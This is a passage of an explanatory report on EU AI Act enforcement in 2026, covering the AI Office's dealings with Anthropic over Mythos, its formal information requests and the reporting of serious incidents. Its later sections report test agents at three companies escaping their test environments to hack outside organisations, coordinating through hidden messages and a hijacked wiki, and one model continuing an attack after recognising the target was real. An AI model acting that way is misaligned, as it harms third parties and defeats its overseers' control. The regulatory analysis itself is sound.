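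Anthropic also had good reasons to be careful. Each additional user of a powerful hacking tool increases the risk of a leak, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each new partner must first meet its security requirements. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that Anthropic might be looking for the best outside testers while trying to minimize leaks and bureaucracy. He called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" compared with the British institute, which has a record of testing models. That institute had tested Mythos Preview early on, so being foreign was not in itself an obstacle.

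This argument is strongest for April and May. On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. It would then have been hard to argue that a hospital supplier could keep the model safe but ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could not. Anthropic didn't argue this, as it had made ENISA an offer a few days earlier.

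From then on, Europe was responsible for some of the delay. Two months after Anthropic announced the model, the EU still had to put in place a framework for using it securely, according to Agence Europe's source. The Commission and ENISA are working on a blueprint for access to advanced models that includes a secure testing platform, but the platform is not due until the end of 2026. Anthropic and the EU also spent months arguing about the type and extent of access ENISA would get, according to Techzine. The details of that argument are not public, so it is hard to say which side was being difficult.

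The wait may have done less harm than the politicians feared. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the parliamentary committee that companies were already successfully using less sophisticated models to find and fix their own flaws. But Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, and some were presumably in software that Europeans also use.

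### The gap for models kept off the EU market

A Model Report is due when a company places a model on the EU market, and Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview off that market. The AI Office therefore had no clear right to a report on what was probably the most dangerous model in the world at the time. Lawyers writing for GGI, an international alliance of law and accounting firms, saw the restricted release as just the kind of practical measure intended by the guidance on systemic risk. A company can therefore follow good safety practice by withholding a model and, awkwardly, avoid reporting on it too.

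The Commission considered a model outside the EU market to be its concern. Regnier said on 17 April that Anthropic had committed to respect the Code, and that this obliged it to assess and mitigate risks from a service "that may or may not be offered in Europe" (Landauro, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*).

Regnier has a good case on assessment, because the Code's duty to keep risks acceptable applies during development as well as at release, so a company can't wait for a European launch to start assessing them. But he spoke of assessing and mitigating risks and did not mention reporting them. Anthropic could have been obliged to assess Mythos Preview thoroughly without having to give the AI Office a copy of the result. A spokesperson's remark at a press briefing is also not a legal interpretation, and the Commission doesn't appear to have published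 a fuller explanation.

CMS doubts that the EU had any authority over Mythos at that stage. It is unsure whether the Act would apply if someone used a model blocked in the EU to hack systems there. It also thinks Anthropic could probably have relied on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model enters the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but CMS believes Glasswing probably didn't count as such testing. That interpretation seems generous to Anthropic, because the partners were scanning software that people use.

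Even without a Model Report, Anthropic might have notified the AI Office of the model. It could have argued that a model it did not intend to sell in Europe was exempt, but it had said in April that it hoped to eventually bring Mythos-level capabilities to all its users. A notification would have contained little about hacking anyway.

The development plans in Model Reports on earlier Claude models and the forecast for cyber offence in Anthropic's confidential framework are more promising sources of early warning. If these documents existed and were informative, the AI Office had some warning of Mythos before the public did. No official has said so, and the Commission's efforts to learn the basics in April and May suggest that any warning contained little detail.

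The Commission could also have designated Mythos Preview as a model with systemic risk on its own initiative. CMS thought this was unlikely to be productive. Designation would probably not have closed the gap, because the Model Report would still have been tied to a release in the EU.

Anthropic may have placed Mythos Preview on the EU market without a public launch. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites the Financial Times as reporting that the new Glasswing members included organisations in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, Sweden and the Netherlands. The definition of placing on the market sets no minimum number of customers, so Anthropic arguably owed a Model Report from the day the first of these organisations started using the model in Europe. But each had to pass the security requirements first, and it is not known when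 any of them did.

### What the release of Fable 5 changed

The gap closed for the newer model a week after the expansion, when Anthropic wrote on 9 June that Fable 5 was "available everywhere today". A Model Report covering both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was therefore due that month.

That report would cover Mythos Preview only if the two models came from the same large pre-training run. Otherwise, Anthropic may never have to submit a report on Mythos Preview, the model that started the dispute.

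The AI Office may have had little notice of Fable 5's launch. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release, and that as far as it knew, no other developer did either. Seven days later it launched Fable 5, saying that its safeguards were now robust enough. Anthropic may have told the AI Office more in private, but it wasn't required to submit the Model Report before the launch.

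The American order probably did not cancel the duty, since Anthropic had already placed the model on the EU market and put it back on sale on 1 July. It could conceivably have delayed the paperwork. American export law defines "technology" to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so a cautious lawyer might have hesitated to send the AI Office a detailed technical report during those 18 days, though there is no evidence that this happened.

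By the end of June, then, the AI Office should have had a detailed risk assessment of a model that ENISA could not use until about September. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic delivered one.

When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give the US government access to its most advanced models and their safeguards before release, and to provide staff to help the government's testers. It has made no comparable public promise to the AI Office.

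### OpenAI's faster handover

OpenAI took advantage of Anthropic's difficulties by offering the Commission access to a new cyber model in May. The offer came in a letter from George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's work with governments. Schaefer identifies the model as GPT-5.5-Cyber and reports that OpenAI was sharing it with the AI Office, businesses and governments, along with security briefings by its engineers. LaCasse describes the two sides as still negotiating on 11 May, so the AI Office may not have been using the model yet. Regnier said only that the talks with OpenAI and with Anthropic were at different stages.

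OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. ENISA had access to it within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Europe waited five months for Mythos, so OpenAI looks much more willing to cooperate than Anthropic.

Circumstances explain some of the difference. ENISA already had earlier OpenAI models, so the two sides presumably had terms they could reuse. GPT-6 Astra was also a new release, while Anthropic has never made Mythos generally available. GPT-5.5-Cyber is a fairer comparison because OpenAI restricted that model too, yet OpenAI offered it to the EU while Anthropic was still declining to share Mythos. OpenAI had a commercial reason to be generous, but the EU benefits from early access whatever the company's motives.

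No public record shows when, or whether, OpenAI submitted a Model Report for GPT-6 Astra. The speed of its handover is not evidence either way, because a company could give ENISA a model on launch day and send the AI Office its risk documents late, or not at all.

### What Brussels learned

Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview and a long one covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so a private briefing would have added little unless it went well beyond them.

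| Item | Owed to the AI Office? | Known to have arrived | Added to the public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Report on Mythos Preview | Probably not, unless Anthropic supplied the model in the EU | Nothing | Nothing |
| Briefings on Mythos Preview | No | Four or five meetings by 11 May, at least one with technical details | A few general remarks by officials |
| Model Report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes, in June | Nothing | Nothing |
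| ENISA's use of Mythos 5 | No, this was a separate arrangement | Use confirmed on 10 September | No known test results |

The Commission's meetings covered the model's capabilities, their implications for European cybersecurity and Anthropic's plans for Glasswing, according to ICTbusiness' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic's Mythos*. If the Commission learned anything new, it was most likely about the plans, because Anthropic told it about ENISA's place in the programme over the weekend before announcing the expansion, a few days before the public found out.

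Officials have said nothing about the model itself that was not already in public documents. Sioli told Parliament in May that "our analysis of the model" showed significant capabilities, and that its cyber skills had grown because its other abilities had. Her office had no access to the model, so the analysis must have relied on what Anthropic had published or told the office and on other people's tests. She may have left out confidential details, as the law would require.

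ENISA's tests are the first chance for an EU body to check Anthropic's descriptions of Mythos for itself. Article 92 of the AI Act gives the Commission the power to test models, but the Commission is not known to have used it here. The Next Web instead credits Article 55 and presents ENISA's tests as one of the first examples of the Act being applied. Regnier attributed the access to "constructive engagement", although Anthropic knew that the Commission had been able since 2 August to demand access for its own evaluation.

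It is also unclear how much the tests can reveal. Neither side has said which safeguards are switched off in ENISA's copy, and testing a model with safeguards on could make it look much less capable than it is. Even with all of them off, ENISA would learn about only one of the four risks for which the Code requires tiers, because it is allowed to use the model only for cyber defence. The terms are confidential, so outsiders don't know whether ENISA can share its findings with the AI Office.

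## The AI Office's first formal requests for information, August 2026

For most of its negotiations with Anthropic over Mythos, the Commission could not require the company to answer its questions. It gained that power on 2 August 2026, and three weeks later the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. In June, Virkkunen had told Parliament that such requests would "become mandatory" from August, according to Agence Europe.

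The Commission has not published the letters or named the companies that received them, but officials have described the questions. These give some idea of what the AI Office didn't know or wasn't sure of after a year of confidential submissions.

### What the Commission can ask for

The European Commission's *Article 91* contains the current text of the power to request information. The power applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, even if the provider has not signed the Code or its model does not have systemic risk. The Commission may demand the documentation that providers had to draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. A company may therefore have to write new answers as well as hand over existing documents.

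Each request must set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may answer for a company, but the company remains responsible for what they write. The Scientific Panel can prompt a request by showing that it needs the information for its work.

Article 91 lets the AI Office question only a model's provider, not the provider's outside testers or cloud supplier, so the Office gets the provider's own account. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission can also question other businesses that may know about a suspected breach.

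The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a company before sending a request. The European Commission says the Office has held informal technical dialogues with providers of the most advanced models since 2025 and has "received information" from them. This statement is the closest the Commission has come to confirming that the companies' regular submissions arrived, though it doesn't mention frameworks or Model Reports.

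### Simple requests, formal decisions and fines

The AI Office titled its August letters "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. The term comes from other EU laws, including the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission can ask for information by simple request or by formal decision. The Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer to either, but it can fine a company for not answering only if it has adopted a formal decision.

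Article 91 does not make this distinction. It states that the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows fines for any failure to comply with a request. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, says in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request "is finable on its own". Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a more lenient procedure, in which the Commission sends a second request if a company does not respond and can fine the company only if it ignores that one too.

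The letters' title suggests that the Commission has chosen the gentler procedure, even if the Act would allow a stricter one. If so, a company that ignored its August letter risked a second letter, while one that gave a misleading answer risked an immediate fine. In March 2026, the Commission published draft procedural rules for such cases, which detail how companies submit documents and defend themselves, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

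The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million, and would be several billion euros for Google or Microsoft. The Commission can fine a company only if the company acted intentionally or negligently, and must first let the company respond to its preliminary findings. It must take the company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

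Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for a misleading answer is the same as for a breach of the duties themselves, so a company that misleads the AI Office about its safety tests risks as large a fine as one that never ran them. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of turnover for a breach but only up to 1% for a misleading answer.

### When the letters went out, and to how many companies

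News reports disagree about the date. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP story, says the Commission announced the requests on 1 September. But Virkkunen told Euractiv in an interview published on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers "this week", and a spokesman confirmed the requests to MLex the same day. Mätzler, who is well placed to know because he works for providers, gives the date as 24 August, the Monday of that week. On 1 September, the Commission publicly repeated what it had told reporters the week before.

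The reports also differ on which companies were asked about which topics. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, describes a single group of more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, all apparently asked about safety, security and training. According to Euractiv's interview, some developers of "the most advanced" models received questions about safety, while more than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

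Mätzler writes that the AI Office sent requests to providers of general-purpose models, with additional questions about Article 55 for those whose models have systemic risk. The figure of more than 30 therefore probably covers the whole round, or nearly all of it, and only a smaller group had to answer the safety questions. The Commission has not said how many companies were in that group.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety request did not go to every provider because the Commission had already had "very close dialogue" with some in recent months. A company could therefore have avoided the safety questions by talking to the AI Office informally, which fits the Commission's policy of using formal powers only where dialogue is not enough. It also means that a company's absence from the list would be a good sign about its dialogue with the AI Office, and its presence a mildly bad one.

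### The questions to developers of the most advanced models

In its safety questions, the Commission asked how companies protect their models and the buildings and hardware that house them, chiefly "to prevent humans or AI from stealing the model", as Virkkunen put it (translated from Euractiv's French text). It also asked how much access companies give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of their models after release.

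A signatory of the Code's safety chapter should already have told the AI Office much of this. The table matches each question with the relevant measures of the Code.

| Question | Relevant measures | What a signatory should already have sent |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against theft | 6.1 and 6.2 on security; 7.3 on the Model Report | The attackers it means to withstand, and every protection it has in place |
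| Access for outside evaluators | 7.4 on outside reports; 3.5 on access after release | The evaluators' reports, with their access and resources, or its grounds for using no evaluator |
| Response to outside recommendations | 7.2 on the decision to proceed | Whether and how outsiders influenced the decision, but no list of recommendations |
| Monitoring after release | 3.5 on monitoring; 7.6 on updates | Findings that changed the risk assessment, in an updated Model Report |

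The question on theft most closely matches the Code, which requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for models and their physical infrastructure. ASIS, an association of security professionals, lists some of the basic protections, such as multi-factor authentication and limits on sharing accounts and devices. The Code also treats a model as a possible insider threat, because it might copy itself out of the company's systems. So even Virkkunen's remark about an AI stealing a model concerns something a Model Report should discuss.

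The AI Office could still have had a serious question for a signatory. Anthropic wrote in its public system card in June that a sophisticated state attacker might have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's dangerous capabilities. If the confidential report was equally frank, the Office would naturally have asked what Anthropic was doing about that risk.

The Code requires a fair amount of detail about outside evaluators but leaves room for gaps. After release, a company must give enough outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, including the model's written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company sends its Model Report to the AI Office around launch day, before most of this access has happened, so the Office might well have to ask how it turned out.

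The Code doesn't require a company to list what outside evaluators recommended or explain why it rejected their advice. Suppose an evaluator recommended another month of tests and the company released the model anyway. The AI Office might find the recommendation in the evaluator's report, if the company attached one, but it would have no account of the company's reasons. A signatory could therefore have sent everything the Code requires and still have had a lot to add on this subject.

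The Code suggests monitoring models after launch through methods such as bug bounties, channels for anonymous reports and analysis of usage logs that protects users' privacy. But a Model Report written before launch can only describe the plan for this monitoring, and the next regular update can be six months away. For Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, that would have been December. Unless something went wrong in the meantime, the AI Office had no right under the Code to a report on what Anthropic's monitoring had found by August.

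Meta, by contrast, never promised to follow any of these measures. If the AI Office put the four questions to Meta, the answers could have been the Office's first detailed information on how Meta protects Muse Spark. The large Chinese developers are in the same position as Meta.

### The questions on copyright and missing summaries

The copyright requests went to developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered the Commission's earlier informal questions. At least six of the seven large American companies had published one or more summaries by early August, and it is unclear whether Amazon had. Any of the six that received a request must have left the informal questions unanswered or had another model without a summary.

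The second possibility was plausible, at least for companies that release many models. But the audit of 7 August found only 20 models without a summary, and several of those came from the same companies. Since there were more than 30 recipients, the Commission must have written to many companies that were not on the auditors' list, or to companies that had published a summary and then did not answer its questions.

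According to Mätzler, the letters show that the AI Office expects providers to have checked whether their models count as general-purpose or as having systemic risk, drafted the necessary documentation, appointed a representative in the EU, and signed the Code or found another way to comply. Most of the seven had presumably taken these basic steps long before. Providers have to send the technical documentation only on request, so the August letters were the AI Office's first real chance to demand it.

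The Commission was fairly strict about missing summaries but lenient about inadequate ones. It could more easily prove that a summary was missing, and with dozens of companies to deal with, it made sense to start with the clear cases.

### Who received the requests, and what they answered

No company has publicly confirmed receiving an August letter. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the French developer Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately. On 1 September, the Commission again declined to name the recipients. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, attributes the refusal to the letters being only simple requests. The Commission has often named the platforms it questioned under the Digital Services Act, so it probably could have named the recipients of these letters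 too.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely American recipients of the safety questions. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the requests Virkkunen mentioned in Dublin in October covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. These are three of the four subjects she had listed in August. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) links the requests to these two companies, whose AI agents had hacked outside organisations during the summer.

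She may have been describing the August letters or a later round on the same subjects. If she meant the August letters, OpenAI and Anthropic both received one. However, the Commission said on 1 September that it was in close contact with both companies about the incidents, and it gave close dialogue as its reason for leaving some developers out, so it may not have sent them letters. When *More than 30 AI companies were covered* appeared, the Commission had confirmed its talks with the two companies but not whether they were on the list. Because the subjects match closely, it is more likely than not that both were August recipients.

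There is no comparable evidence for Google, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI or Meta. No source reports a letter to Meta. This is a guess about the Commission's priorities, but Meta would have been an obvious company to ask, because it had not signed the Code and Borak names it, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, as a company whose models had been involved in hacking incidents that year.

The deadlines for replying to the August letters are not public, and neither the Commission nor any company has said what replies arrived or when. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their incidents, which suggests that both had told it something by then, but it may not have been following up on replies to the August letters.

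The Commission does not appear to have taken any further formal step. AFP described the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November, three European organisations that work on AI policy, two members of Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with the rest of the Commission's powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They probably would not have asked for this if the Commission had visibly begun using those powers.

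### Had the companies sent too little?

The Commission wrote to companies about copyright because they had failed to publish a document or answer a question. It may have asked about safety because the earlier submissions were thin, or because it wanted to confirm and update what it already had.

The Commission's policy of using formal powers only when dialogue is not enough supports the first explanation. Virkkunen said the Commission had not sent requests to developers with whom it was in close dialogue, so the developers it did ask had presumably told it less. Bertuzzi reported that an AI Office official had complained in March that larger providers were hesitant to share information. If the requests Euronews described in October were the August letters, the Office sent them after judging the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

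But the choice of subjects is weaker evidence than it looks, because Mätzler's account suggests that the AI Office asked providers of models with systemic risk the same additional questions. A regulator that sends several companies the same questions will ask some of them for things they have already provided. It may send them all the same questions to compare the answers, or because a few never signed the Code and had provided almost nothing.

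The summer's incidents also gave the AI Office a reason to ask again. A Model Report from June would describe how a company thought its test environments and security worked. After agents at two leading companies broke into outside systems, a careful regulator would want to know whether even detailed descriptions were still true.

A formal answer also carries more legal weight than a Model Report. The Act allows fines for misleading answers to an Article 91 request. It has no equally explicit penalty for misleading statements in documents sent under a voluntary code, although such statements could help to prove a breach of Article 55. The AI Office could therefore ask a question whose answer it already had on file, so that the company would have to confirm that answer and risk a fine if it was misleading. This would be sensible even if every Model Report had arrived complete and on time.

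Each explanation is probably true for some companies and some questions. The question about outside recommendations goes beyond what the Code requires, so it is weak evidence of whether signatories kept their promises. The question about monitoring mostly concerns events after the reports were due. Only the questions on theft and on evaluators' access before release cover information that a signatory should certainly have sent, so they are the strongest evidence that companies sent too little.

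Virkkunen said that some companies had not published the required copyright form, but she mentioned no missing safety framework or Model Report. A missing document would have been the simplest reason to request information. She may have been discreet because the safety documents, unlike the copyright summaries, are confidential. Still, her remarks are consistent with most signatories having sent the AI Office something, and the Office finding parts of it too general or out of date.

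## The escaped test agents of summer 2026 and the reporting of serious incidents

The AI Office sent its August letters after AI agents under test at three American companies hacked outside organisations. An agent is a model that uses tools and works through many steps with little human direction. OpenAI disclosed one case on 21 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three on 30 July, and Meta confirmed one on 5 August. All three were measuring how well their models could hack, and none meant the models to reach real targets.

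The summer's break-ins are the best-documented events so far that might fall under the duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. But the Commission has publicly confirmed receiving only one incident report, about a different and much milder event.

### How the reporting works

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

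- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the Act alone, a hack counts as a serious incident only if it causes one of the listed harms, for instance by disabling a power grid.

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days for general-purpose models. Commitment 9 of the Code sets deadlines in days and adds a category for cybersecurity. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, lists the deadlines.

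| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Under the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, the reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, however long ago the incident happened. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It can group similar incidents if it meets the deadline for the earliest one.

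The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, the company's response, and what the company recommends the authorities do. A root-cause analysis and any related patterns, such as near misses, can follow later. A company that doesn't know something yet has to record the gap, so a first report can be short and incomplete.

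The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, with fields that follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. It wanted reports to be consistent and transparent, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). The guide by act legal suggests that the template has no clear field for marking a report as the first, an update or the last. The Commission also said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the guide leaves open whether this will hold in practice.

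Companies have had little official help with borderline cases. The European Commission (2025) issued draft guidance on serious incidents in September 2025, but it covers high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes the duty in Article 55.

It is also unclear how well the companies had prepared. Signatories must check news reports, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents, and give users and other outsiders a way to report them. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for information on frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found none. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal response plans with protocols for AI safety incidents. The others may have had internal plans too, but outsiders could not tell who at these companies would contact the AI Office, or when.

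### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report, agents in training began leaving each other messages in an internal software service in May, about two months before the break-in, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. The agents then used the same service to reach the internet.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. An internal team noticed some of the messages and the internet access in late May. On 27 June, after a security alert, staff linked unusual network activity to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call responders advised that the test could continue. After the service broke down on 4 July, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They closed the gaps they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

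The agents were back on the internet the next day. They were looking for solutions to their test and inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, might have them, so they broke into it. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on dozens of its servers, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account at a company OpenAI does not name and an application run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

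Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe. OpenAI did not connect its own test with the break-in until 20 July, after an alert about a different part of the agents' activity. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists this delay of about a week among the report's main findings.

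A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the hacking. The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards. Agents running on it also executed code on a Hugging Face server, and one of them copied part of a private dataset into a public dataset.

### The incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found six in which a Claude model had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. The earliest dated from April. None of the organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed.

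The tests were exercises in which the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional network. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it had no internet access. In fact it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, a company called Irregular. The three models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It went on even after its written reasoning recognised that the system was real.
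- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems ran. It used what it collected to enter a security company's infrastructure, having reasoned that the whole setting was a simulation.
- An unreleased research prototype broke into a third company's application, then stopped once it had concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as intended). That is a fair description of the prototype's case, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model did not stop its attack even though it knew the target was real.

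Meta's incident is the least documented. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who blamed a "misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving one of Meta's models internet access. The model then used a security flaw to get into another company's systems. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites a person familiar with the matter who said it had also changed the hacked company's internal systems.

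Meta has not publicly named the victim. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026), Meta released the model in July. The test could have taken place before or after the release, and the timing matters a good deal for the legal position.

### What Brussels was told, and when

A Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of the incidents "bilaterally before they become public" (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The official expected more information from the companies and left open whether the Commission would follow up more formally. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August.

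This is among the clearest evidence that the Commission sometimes learns things before the public does, though in these cases by less than a week. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July and went public on 21 July, so it could have told the Commission about the link only about a day early. Anthropic identified its cases on 24 July and published them on 30 July, so it could have given at most six days' notice. The official did not say whether these notices were formal incident reports or phone calls, and the text of neither has been made public.

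Both companies then voluntarily handed over documents. Euronews reported that the AI Office judged these insufficient before it sent its formal requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates those requests to October and says the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and whether they had hit organisations based in the EU.

However, according to Constantin, Virkkunen told the Act's Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. That description fits the August round better. She also gave a new detail, that the questions on security included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. She may have been describing the August letters more fully, or the Commission may have sent more specific ones later.

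The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more in November. Uuk, summarising an article by the news service Rapporteur, lists the subjects that a spokesperson gave:

- how many incidents there had been;
- where the EU was affected;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response;
- reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

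The first two questions are surprisingly basic for November. A company that had reported each incident and sent an update every four weeks would already have given the number of reportable incidents and the victims of each. So the questions suggest that the AI Office did not have a full set of such reports. It might also have wanted to hear about incidents too minor to report, or to get answers that would expose the company to a fine if they were misleading.

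In early December, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission was "currently assessing the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic". This appears to be the first public confirmation that any company had answered a formal request about safety. The contents of the replies are confidential, and the spokesperson did not say which round of questions the companies had answered.

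Bloomberg also reported on 4 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or delay them until January. The spokesperson did not confirm this and said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information".

These reports do not mention Meta. Its case closely resembles Anthropic's and involved the same testing partner, so the Commission would have had reason to ask Meta about it. If the Commission did ask, nobody has disclosed it.

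### The one confirmed incident report

The report the Commission has confirmed came from OpenAI and concerns a dormant German-language wiki. Outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had taken over the site for two months in the spring and used it to pass messages to each other, writing roughly 18,000 posts. According to The Next Web, OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment. Reuters had found that the company's leadership knew about it weeks before saying anything.

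Regnier, the Commission spokesperson, then confirmed that OpenAI had submitted an incident report. He said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take. He would not say when the report had arrived. The AI Office knew about the wiki before the public did if OpenAI filed the report in August, but may have learned about it from the news if OpenAI filed after the researchers went public.

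This is the only incident with a confirmed report, which is odd because the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm. Perhaps OpenAI had become more careful because the Commission could by then impose fines. The site was also in German, so the case had a more obvious link to the EU than a break-in at Hugging Face, whose headquarters are in New York. A company risks little by reporting a doubtful case, since a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

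OpenAI and Anthropic may also have filed reports on the July incidents without anyone mentioning them publicly. Regnier was answering a question about the wiki and had no obligation to list what else the AI Office held. One report has been publicly confirmed, and any others have been neither confirmed nor denied.

### Which incidents met the definition

Whether the companies had to file formal reports depends partly on whether one applies the Act's own list of harms or the Code's longer one. The table leaves out, for now, the question of whether the Act covers tests.

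| Incident | Harm on the Act's list | Serious cybersecurity breach under the Code | First report due under the Code | Formal report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | None established | Yes | 25 July | None confirmed |
| Anthropic's three cases | None established | Probably | 29 July | None confirmed |
| Meta's case | Unknown | Probably, but Meta has not signed | No fixed date | None confirmed |
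| OpenAI and the German wiki | None apparent | Doubtful | Unclear | Confirmed, date unknown |

Under the Act's list alone, the Hugging Face break-in is a borderline case. Nobody died, and a platform for sharing models is hardly critical infrastructure like a power grid. Hugging Face lost control of credentials and private code, which might be serious harm to property if that term covers digital assets and clean-up costs. The third item on the list could also apply if the agents copied personal data about Europeans, because the protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU.

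The same point matters for Anthropic, which has not said what was in the several hundred database rows. The Commission's question about where the EU was affected may therefore help it decide whether the incidents were reportable.

The Code is clearer because it names cyberattacks. A lawyer could still argue that, because Commitment 9 is about serious incidents, the five-day deadline applies only to a cyberattack that also causes a harm on the Act's list. But the other three deadlines already cover those harms, so that reading would make the cyberattack category nearly useless. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, which most naturally reads as a promise to report events like these.

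On that reading, OpenAI's private notice was in time if it contained the seven required items, and Anthropic's was in time if it arrived by 29 July, the day before publication. Both companies could then have met the first deadline without filling in the template, because signatories only have to provide the information. It is less clear whether they met the later deadlines. OpenAI had shut down the last known copy of the prototype by 29 July. If that resolved the incident, a final report with a root-cause analysis was due by 27 September, yet in November the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been. But the Code doesn't make clear when an incident like this is resolved, and OpenAI was still changing its safeguards in late August.

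The date on which OpenAI became aware is also debatable. By 5 July, its responders had evidence that an intruder had administrator-level control of an internal service, and a week earlier they had linked suspicious activity there to the agents. If this was already a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report was due by 10 July, one day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The counterargument is that the agents had so far damaged only OpenAI's own systems, and that the leaders of the response did not understand what the messages meant. Still, a deadline that runs from awareness gives a company more time if its teams don't talk to each other.

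A company that doesn't check its test records for incidents may have none to report. Anthropic's models broke into outside systems as early as April, but Anthropic learned of it only in July, because it went through old test records after reading about a competitor. Outside researchers revealed the wiki. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have reported no similar incidents, but this is little evidence that none occurred unless they have done comparable reviews.

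### The exemption for research and testing

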